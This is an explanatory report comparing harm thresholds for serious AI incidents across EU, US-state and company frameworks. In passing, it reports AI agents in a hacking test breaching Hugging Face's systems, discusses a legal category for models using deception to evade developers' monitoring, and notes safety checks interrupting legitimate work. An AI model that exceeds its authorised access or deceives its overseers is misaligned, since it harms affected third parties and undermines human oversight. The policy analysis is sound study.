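# Moving Historical Baselines as Thresholds for Serious AI Harm

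## Fixed and moving thresholds: the basic ideas

A harm threshold is the level of harm that triggers a duty, an alarm or a label such as "serious". Most fields that deal with accidents have one. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death makes an incident "serious", and providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents. International aviation rules require a country to investigate any aircraft accident on its territory that kills or seriously injures someone. A clinical trial's protocol may require recruitment to stop after a set number of patients have died. The US government's terrorism insurance programme shares insurers' losses only once they pass $200 million across the industry in a year. EM-DAT, a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium, includes any disaster that killed at least ten people, and events with fewer deaths can qualify on other grounds.

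People who write a threshold for serious AI harm can choose a number in advance or ask whether a new event is worse than what has already happened. Comparison with the past is attractive because nobody has long experience of AI accidents, so any number chosen in advance looks arbitrary. But AI is spreading so fast that last year's experience may be a poor guide to what anyone should tolerate next year.

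Past disasters have shaped safety rules in other industries too. Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that several dangerous industries adopted thresholds surprisingly late, often only after an incident that caught the public's attention. The United States first introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after a series of failures that included the Teton Dam in 1976. A disaster can prompt a rule like this without determining the number used as its threshold, and later disasters may or may not change that number.

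### Six kinds of threshold

A *fixed threshold* is a written level that changes only by an explicit decision, never automatically in response to an event, however bad. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities in its models, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Fixed thresholds can still be revised. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and recorded the revision in a public list of versions.

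An *indexed threshold* moves according to a formula, usually one that tracks inflation or population. If a law sets the line at $1 billion of damage and prices rise by 3 per cent, next year's line is $1.03 billion, which represents the same amount of damage at the new prices.

A *worst-so-far threshold* equals the harm caused by the most harmful event on record. Suppose the worst AI accident to date killed 10 people. An accident that kills 9 falls below the threshold. One that kills 200 exceeds it and raises it to 200, so a later accident that kills 150, fifteen times the old record, does not count. The threshold can only rise, and if the hazard stays the same, new records become rarer as more events are recorded.

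Neither the EU's AI Act nor the two main American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, contain a rule of this kind. Comparisons with the past enter AI policy instead through companies' own safety frameworks, vague words such as "serious", and what people have grown used to. For instance, OpenAI reserves its highest capability level, Critical, for abilities that open a qualitatively new route to severe harm with "no ready precedent". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses the word "unprecedented". Read literally, such wording works much like a worst-so-far threshold, because an attack has a precedent once it has happened. OpenAI limits this problem by also listing concrete abilities that count as Critical in each field, and these do not change when something bad happens.

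A *rolling baseline* is an average or percentile of a recent period that moves forward in time. Meteorologists judge whether a summer is hot by comparing it with a 30-year average, and they move the 30-year period forward every decade, so a summer that was hot by the standard of 1990 may be ordinary now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a cut-off that moves in much the same way, though it involves no average. It defines frontier AI, the class of systems that auditors should examine, as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on general tests of capability. A model can therefore drop out of the class without changing, because its competitors have improved. The paper also warns against fixed numbers, citing early regulations that identified frontier models by the amount of computation in their initial training as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong.

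A *frozen-year baseline* compares the present with the tools or conditions of one past year. To decide whether a model gives a novice real help towards a known biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline stays at 2021 however capable the models of 2027 or 2028 turn out to be.

A *named-event threshold* takes its level from one past disaster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework, covers novel weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". This level is fixed, even though it refers to a past catastrophe, as a worst-so-far threshold does. If a deadlier pandemic occurred in 2030, Anthropic's threshold would stay at the level of COVID-19, while a threshold set at "the worst pandemic so far" would rise. The two levels already differ,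 because by most estimates the influenza of 1918 killed more people than COVID-19 did.

One threshold can mix these kinds. Anthropic treats AI research as dangerously automated if, among other conditions, progress runs at double the fastest sustained rate the company has observed "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This baseline is a record of speed rather than harm, and because of the qualifying phrase, faster years no longer raise it once AI is doing a significant share of the research.

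### Harm, risk and capability

Several of these examples are not strictly thresholds on harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern what a model could help somebody do, so a model can cross them before it has hurt anyone. People who work on AI policy use "threshold" for levels of harm that has occurred, levels of risk and levels of capability, and switching between these meanings within an argument leads to mistakes.

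*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave its 166 expert participants definitions of several kinds of threshold. It defines a threshold as a predefined point above which additional mitigations (protective measures) are necessary. A risk threshold is set by the probability and severity of harm, and a capability threshold by what a model can do and whether adequate mitigations are in place. The survey also defines training compute thresholds, which depend on the computing resources used in training, and "red lines", which are capabilities unacceptable whatever the mitigations. All of these are forward-looking, and none is based on harm that has already happened, which is what most accident reporting rules measure.

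Nuclear regulation illustrates the difference between a risk threshold and a harm threshold. Behrens and Özcan report that the US regulator requires operators to demonstrate a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors at that limit would produce, on average, one damaged core a century. Because a plant can exceed the limit without having an accident, or have an accident while staying below it, somebody has to estimate the probability of core damage to determine whether the plant complies, and counting past accidents is not enough.

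Few AI companies set limits in that form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts their practice with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. The paper argues that a capability score leaves out much of what determines whether harm follows, such as who the attackers are, which makes it harder to justify a given level of protection.

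*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, points out that OpenAI uses the figure in its definition of severe harm to classify capabilities and attaches no probability to it. The figure helps OpenAI decide which capabilities to monitor, but does not specify how likely a disaster of that size must be for the company to refuse to proceed. The definition can therefore mislead readers who take it as a limit on risk.

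*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the cybersecurity thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause at a severe scale, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model may therefore reach OpenAI's High level, the one below Critical, without reaching DeepMind's threshold.

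OpenAI's Astra, a model released in September 2026, shows how a capability threshold works in practice. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for the company to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and that it was pausing internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that the new safeguards were sufficient (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). No harmful event by Astra had prompted the delay or the extra protection.

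Another pause that summer did follow an event. OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks after AI agents running one of its hacking tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A fixed threshold may go unchanged for years and then come up for revision in the same month that a model first approaches it.

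### Near misses, marginal risk and standing harm

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two airliners passing within metres of each other. Whether an event counts as a near miss depends on the threshold. The Hugging Face intrusion was at most a near miss if the threshold is thousands of deaths, but it did cause serious harm if the threshold is unauthorised entry into somebody else's computers. Near misses do not move a worst-so-far threshold, because it depends only on the harm that events actually caused.

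*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds to what already exists, as opposed to the total, or absolute, risk. It equals R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the risk with the new system and R₀ is the baseline risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates R₀ from how often comparable events happened without language models, and then considers what the models add. According to the paper, the method applies differently to scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, because those have no earlier frequency to start from.

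One reason to use marginal risk is that catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is hard to estimate, while a comparison may be feasible even when both totals are uncertain, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also prefers marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is stated in absolute numbers rather than as a percentage, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

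The result then depends on the choice of R₀. Williams and colleagues list several candidates: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes more broadly between static historical standards, set at one point in time, and assessments of what a model adds. A frozen-year baseline combines the two because it measures what a model adds relative to a fixed year.

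*Standing harm* is continuing harm spread over many people, with no single event that marks its start. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how harm can build up through many separate uses and decisions. For example, institutions that keep relying on similar AI recommendations may reinforce the same bias across many cases. Any threshold that counts harm per event can miss standing harm. A rule that applies at 50 deaths in one incident would cover an explosion that kills 50 people, but not a product that kills one person a week for a year, for a total of 52.

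### Two rival claims

One objection to moving thresholds is that a threshold which rises with experience leads people to accept more harm. The best-developed version of this objection concerns marginal risk. If a type of attack would kill 100 people a year without AI, a company might release any model that adds no more than 5 deaths a year to the level its predecessor left. If ten models in a row each add 5, the figure reaches 150 without any release breaking the rule. Against a frozen-year baseline, the tenth model would show an increase of 50. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential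 growth in overall risk.

Williams and colleagues add that the erosion could be sudden, since one company that drops its protections could give many others grounds to do so at once. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. However, these arguments are about baselines for risk, and they apply only by analogy to a threshold set by the worst harm so far. They also mostly describe how the level changes. The claim that people come to feel differently about the harm itself is a further, psychological one.

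The opposing claim is that a fixed threshold is crossed so often that people ignore it. If AI systems cause five incidents a year above the threshold, and use grows tenfold with no change in the rate of harm per use, there will be fifty such incidents a year. An office with the staff to investigate five properly may file most of the fifty without a proper investigation. OpenAI defends its very high bar for severe harm by saying it chose the bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In *Path to Astra*, it also warns that the model's safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity, and says it plans to adjust them to reduce needless interruptions.

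Those interruptions are false alarms, and a better detector could remove some of them without changing the threshold. When fifty real incidents exceed a fixed threshold, however, none of them is a false alarm. Concluding that the threshold should rise then requires the further premise that frequent warnings weaken people's response even when every warning is true.

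## How laws define a serious AI incident

Legislators have so far relied on fixed thresholds for serious AI harm, some expressed as numbers and many as adjectives. The best-known figures differ widely, but they serve different purposes. In the European Union, one death makes an incident serious, and this threshold determines which events companies must report after they happen. California, New York and Illinois use a figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured to define a risk that companies must assess in advance. The three states also have a separate list of incidents that companies must report, some of which need involve only one injured person.

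### The EU's definition

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- (a) somebody's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
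- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail, but it is only a draft, released for consultation in September 2025. The Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed amendments to the Act that November.

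The meaning of death is clear, but harm to health needs interpretation, and the draft sets a low bar for it. Besides life-threatening injuries, it counts a temporary impairment of a bodily function, a condition that puts somebody in hospital or prolongs their stay, and psychological illness that interferes with daily life. Harm to one person is enough, and the AI system need not cause it directly. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor relying on that reading chooses the wrong treatment, the patient's resulting injury counts.

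A disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Seriousness is fairly easy to establish, since the draft's examples range from an imminent threat to life down to "disruption in social and economic activities". The irreversibility requirement excludes far more incidents. Examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of specialised equipment that is hard to replace, contaminated soil or water, and patient records that cannot be reliably reconstructed. A day-long city blackout caused by an AI system would not qualify if it did no lasting damage, although any resulting death would count under (a).

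Clause (c) does not contain the word "serious", so read literally it would cover any breach of anti-discrimination law by an AI system. The Commission's draft narrows the clause to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission's reason is that without a filter, authorities could receive a flow of reports that call for no action. It narrowed the clause before the first report had arrived, by interpreting the Act rather than amending it.

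The draft treats property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. It adds that the damage should in any case exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. For environmental damage, it uses a list of factors from an EU directive on environmental crime, including the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and the "baseline condition of the affected environment".

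### Who has to report in the EU, and from when

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report a serious incident to the national authorities immediately, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died. It is 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a serious incident that also breaks EU law and harms people's collective interests in several member states.

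Article 73's duty to report has applied since 2 August 2026, but it currently covers little because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. It did not postpone Article 73, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows.

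Even after those dates, anyone who counts serious AI incidents from Article 73 reports alone will miss many deaths and injuries. Makers of medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, because they already report other incidents under medical-device law. The Commission's draft takes the same approach to several other sectors with their own reporting rules, including energy, water and finance. Cars and aircraft fall outside Article 73. The Omnibus also moved machinery outside it, and the Commission must write equivalent duties into machinery law by August 2028.

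A separate duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

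Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, however, and the Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. The Commission's draft relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to help bridge the gap. Companies that sign the Code undertake to send a first report within these limits:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
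- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The cybersecurity category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). It matters because a stolen model may not have hurt anybody yet.

### The OECD's ladder

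The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions for three levels of severity, which the Commission tries to follow where it can. An *AI hazard* is an event that could have led to harm. An *AI incident* causes actual harm, such as an injury of any severity, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. A *serious AI incident* is almost the same as the EU's serious incident, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the two definitions.

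The OECD and EU definitions differ in two ways that affect what counts as a serious incident. The OECD counts a violation of rights only if it is serious. The EU's statute doesn't have this condition, but the Commission's draft adds it. The OECD also includes a "series of events", so its definition could cover standing harm.

The most serious category is the *AI disaster*, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. This threshold depends on who suffers the harm. A computer failure at one hospital might overwhelm an island with no other hospital but barely affect a large city. The threshold can also rise over time, because a society that builds up its emergency services can absorb events that would once have been disasters. This differs from getting used to harm, because the better-prepared society suffers less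 from the same event.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 dead and 31 seriously injured would meet the threshold.

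The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or it evades the control of its developer or user. If a criminal used a model to destroy $2 billion worth of data but supervised every step, the incident would probably fall outside the definition.

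An earlier version of the bill set the figure at more than 100 people and covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators halved the number of people, which made the threshold stricter, but they also limited it to single incidents. If an AI system carried out a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the limit unless a court treated them all as a single incident.

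SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which presumably means that the 50-person or billion-dollar outcome has occurred;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
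- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Two of these types of incident require only one bodily injury, which need not be serious. The deception category doesn't require any injury. The statute's whistleblower section uses a slightly wider list, which also includes theft of model weights that results only in property damage. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

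New York's RAISE Act also began with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Within months, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole text with one that follows California's definitions almost word for word, including its threshold of 50 deaths, apparently because legislators wanted to match California.

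The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A developer active in all three states will have to report the same event to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

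### Sorting the definitions

The table below sorts the definitions by the kinds of threshold introduced earlier. "Fixed wording" means that the text stays the same but contains no number, so someone has to judge whether an event meets it.

| Source | What meets the definition | Kind of threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 3(49)(a) | One death | Fixed |
| EU, Article 3(49)(a) | Serious harm to one person's health | Fixed wording |
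| EU, Article 3(49)(b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Fixed wording |
| EU, Article 3(49)(c) | Breach of fundamental rights obligations; only large-scale breaches under the draft guidance | Fixed wording |
| EU, Article 3(49)(d) | Serious harm to property; above 5% of purchase price under the draft guidance | Fixed percentage of a past price |
| EU, Article 3(49)(d) | Serious harm to the environment, judged partly by its baseline condition | Rolling or frozen-year baseline, depending on the date chosen |
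| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Fixed wording |
| California, New York, Illinois | Risk of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Fixed |
| California, New York, Illinois | Risk of more than $1 billion in property damage | Fixed, not indexed |
| California, New York, Illinois | Stolen weights or loss of control, with one death or injury | Fixed |
| California, New York, Illinois | Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Marginal risk, with no stated baseline |
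| OECD, incident and serious incident | Listed harms, at two levels of severity | Fixed wording |
| OECD, disaster | Disruption that may exceed a community's ability to cope | Relative to present capacity; none of the six kinds |

None of these is a worst-so-far threshold, and none refers to a named disaster.

### Where comparison with the past comes in

People judge whether a disruption is serious by comparing it with what experience has taught them is ordinary. An official who has read 200 reports of short outages may not consider the next one serious, even if it would have alarmed them in their first year. Article 3(49) does nothing to prevent this shift in judgment. The Commission's draft prevents some of it, because one criterion, admission to hospital, does not depend on how many other patients AI systems have harmed. The criterion "disruption in social and economic activities" leaves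 much more to an official's judgment.

"Significant," which the draft uses for fundamental rights, has the same weakness. The draft also refers to the "significant incident" of EU cybersecurity law, meaning an incident that causes or could cause severe operational disruption. An incident that a company has reported because severe disruption occurred also counts as serious under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. The Commission's case for narrowing clause (c) is that authorities should not receive reports that call for no action. By that reasoning, a large rise in reports would be a reason to interpret "significantly" more strictly, which could raise the threshold further. Article 73 is too new to have produced a record of decisions, so whether officials will do this is a guess.

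The property test compares the current cost of damage with the property's original price. For a machine that cost €100,000, the damage must exceed 5 per cent of that price, or €5,000. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a repair that cost €4,000 when the machine was new will cost about €5,400 ten years later. The same damage would then exceed the 5 per cent threshold, although the machine must also have become unusable for its purpose.

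The draft does not set a date for the environment's "baseline condition", and the choice of date can affect how serious the harm appears. Suppose AI-controlled plants pollute the same river three times. The third spill may look minor if assessors compare it with the state of the river just before, because the river was already dirty. Comparing the river with a survey made before the first spill would show the combined damage from all three.

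The three American statutes set their own baseline by excluding risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a test of marginal risk, since it concerns what the model adds to libraries and the open web. Because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same dangerous answers. This prevents risk from rising gradually from one model to the next. But the baseline has no date, so it moves as more information becomes public. The statutes also leave open whether a model's answers count as another source once somebody posts them on a website, as they arguably could.

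The clause on deception refers to "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the statutes do not identify the earlier level of risk to compare against. A developer could compare the model's risk with its risk before the deception came to light, or with the risk of the company's previous model. If the previous model was also risky, the second comparison would show a smaller increase.

The EU's Code of Practice makes the most explicit comparison, though it concerns risk before release rather than harm afterward. A company may classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has passed the full risk assessment. The new model must not create materially different routes to harm, and it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company may then skip some steps, including independent external evaluation. The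 baseline can move as companies complete assessments of newer models. Small increases in risk could add up, but requiring a full assessment of the reference model limits the total increase.

### Who can change the definitions

Only the EU's legislators can amend Article 3(49). In 2026, the Omnibus changed or added several other definitions in the same article but left this one unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can revise its own guidance much more easily than legislators can amend the Act, so the working meaning of "serious" may change several times while the statute stays the same.

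California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review covers who must comply, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets how much harm counts. In New York, the office that administers the law must publish a yearly report from 2028 with any recommended updates to the law, which could include changes to the harm figures. Illinois requires a similar report from 2029. These bodies can only advise on the definitions. New York's office may also write rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements, but the statute does not expressly allow it to change the figures of 50 people or $1 billion.

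The provisions that set the billion-dollar limit in the three states do not adjust it for inflation, so the limit becomes stricter every year without a vote. At 3 per cent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money ($1 billion / 1.03¹⁰). At 5 per cent, it will be worth about $614 million. To cover the same amount of damage after ten years of 3 per cent inflation, the limit would have to rise to about $1.34 billion.

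Inflation gradually makes the property test easier to meet but doesn't affect the casualty test of 50 people. An AI-run cyberattack that destroyed property worth $800 million today would fall below the limit. At 3 per cent annual inflation, the same destruction ten years later would cost about $1.08 billion and exceed it. A worst-so-far threshold moves in the opposite direction, becoming harder to meet as worse incidents occur.

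Without indexation, inflation will bring more companies as well as more events under these laws, and it will reduce the real value of the fines. A "large" frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. After ten years of 3 per cent inflation, that threshold would be worth about $372 million in today's money, so the heavier duties would apply to smaller companies. The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million in all three states, would be worth about $744,000.

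## How AI companies' safety frameworks use past baselines

California, New York and Illinois leave each large developer to write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The companies compare new models with the past far more explicitly than legislators do. Their frameworks refer to the tools of 2021, the AI models of 2023, the pace of research in 2024 and the consequences of COVID-19.

### OpenAI's two levels of harm

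OpenAI uses two harm thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet the newer threshold for deaths but not the older one. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the older thresholds are 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for financial damage.

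OpenAI says it uses the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks and may define catastrophe there differently from the law. The lower figures follow SB 53, except that OpenAI counts only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. This difference probably matters little, because OpenAI gives the figures as examples and the statute binds the company anyway.

The lower figures have barely changed what OpenAI looks for in a model. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers of the newer document repeat the High and Critical levels of the older one almost word for word. OpenAI has therefore used nearly the same descriptions of capability for two levels of harm, one at least forty times as large as the other.

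### Comparing with the tools of 2021

OpenAI decides whether a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry by comparing it with the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. This requires OpenAI to estimate how far a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, would get with those tools and how much further the same person would get with the model.

Suppose 5 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20 per cent with a model released in 2026, and 23 per cent with its 2027 successor. The 2027 model adds 3 percentage points over its predecessor, but the increase that counts is the 18 points since 2021.

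OpenAI also uses 2021 in deciding which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 only as an example of the date for those tools, so a later reviewer could pick another year without amending the criterion.

A fixed baseline year also becomes harder to use over time. Volunteers recruited in 2026 have had years of practice with chatbots, and search engines now answer many questions with AI. Testers can no longer observe what a novice would do with the tools of 2021, so they must estimate it from old results or from restricted versions of today's tools.

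The lowest biological and chemical tier in the Frontier Governance Framework covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without specifying a date. The next tier up refers to 2021. As AI-written material spreads across the web, public information gets better, and a more capable model can fit the lowest tier. A future model could therefore fit both tiers, offering little beyond what is public by then but a great deal beyond what was public in 2021.

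For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI uses 2024 instead. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. A model can reach Critical by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. If the interval fell to ten weeks one year and four the next, progress would be five times as fast as in 2024, but a comparison with the previous year would show only a 2.5-fold speedup.

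### Does "no ready precedent" expire?

OpenAI generally defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors", and Critical capabilities as those that open a route to severe harm with "no ready precedent". A High model needs adequate safeguards only before release, whereas a Critical one can lead to a halt in development. If a disaster could set a precedent that moved a capability from Critical to High, a developer could resume training because the harm had already happened.

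If an expert used a model to design a new pathogen in 2028 and the outbreak killed thousands of people, the route would have a precedent by 2029. On the general definition alone, another model with the same ability would then merely increase an existing risk.

OpenAI's specific tests mostly prevent its thresholds from shifting as the baseline moves, though less well in biology than elsewhere. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This test doesn't depend on how many such attacks have already occurred. An alternative test is whether a model can carry out "novel strategies" for cyberattacks when given only a broad goal. That test could weaken as the strategies become familiar. The tests for AI research don't mention novelty.

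In biology, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". After the imagined outbreak, the pathogen would no longer be novel, so helping an expert make it again would not meet this test. It might not meet the High threshold either, because that threshold concerns help to novices. A second biological test covers a model that can, when connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a "regulated or novel" threat by itself. A model that could do this with the pathogen would still meet the second test, provided that governments had put the pathogen on a regulated list by then.

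A model that can help design one new pathogen can presumably help design another, so the same capability would usually stay Critical. The exception is a model that can only help copy a disaster that has already occurred. OpenAI could close this gap by defining "novel" relative to a fixed date, just as it uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI reserves the right to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

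The size of any increase in "overall risk" depends on the starting point. Suppose that attacks of some kind would kill 100 people a year, that a rival's release raises this to 150, and that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 153. OpenAI's change would add 2 per cent to the level after the rival's release, but the total would be 53 per cent higher than before that release. OpenAI describes the rival's release as an increase in "the baseline risk", which suggests that it would measure from 150.

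OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer. If the rival blocked 40 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI had been blocking 99 per cent, OpenAI could fall to 50 per cent and still keep its promise. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent that fall. The duty to announce the change is a stronger protection than it may appear, because it would let regulators and other companies contest the calculation.

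### COVID-19 and the models of 2023

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) uses "catastrophe" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no casualty figure. Anthropic deals with SB 53's numbers in separate documents. A model crosses the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop and deploy a weapon on the scale of COVID-19.

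The pandemic's death toll is uncertain. Countries reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, which estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. A weapon expected to kill 10 million people would be deadlier than the pandemic by the first figure but not by the second. A named disaster is therefore a less exact threshold than it seems, though the difference may not matter for a judgement this rough.

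Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold covered damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19", according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. This was close to a worst-so-far threshold, because after a deadlier pandemic, a weapon would have had to surpass that one too. The revision lowered the required level of harm and tied it to one event. It also made the capability test harder to meet. A model used to qualify if it could "significantly help" a capable team, but now it must be able to stand in for the missing specialist.

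Anthropic had signalled the change in April, in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.7. The company wrote that the old wording, read literally, already applied to "many models", that this reading was a poor guide to the risks it cared about, and that it would probably revise the text. There was good reason to do so, because a test that many ordinary models pass does little to identify the dangerous ones. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting bad wording or moving a threshold because models have reached it.

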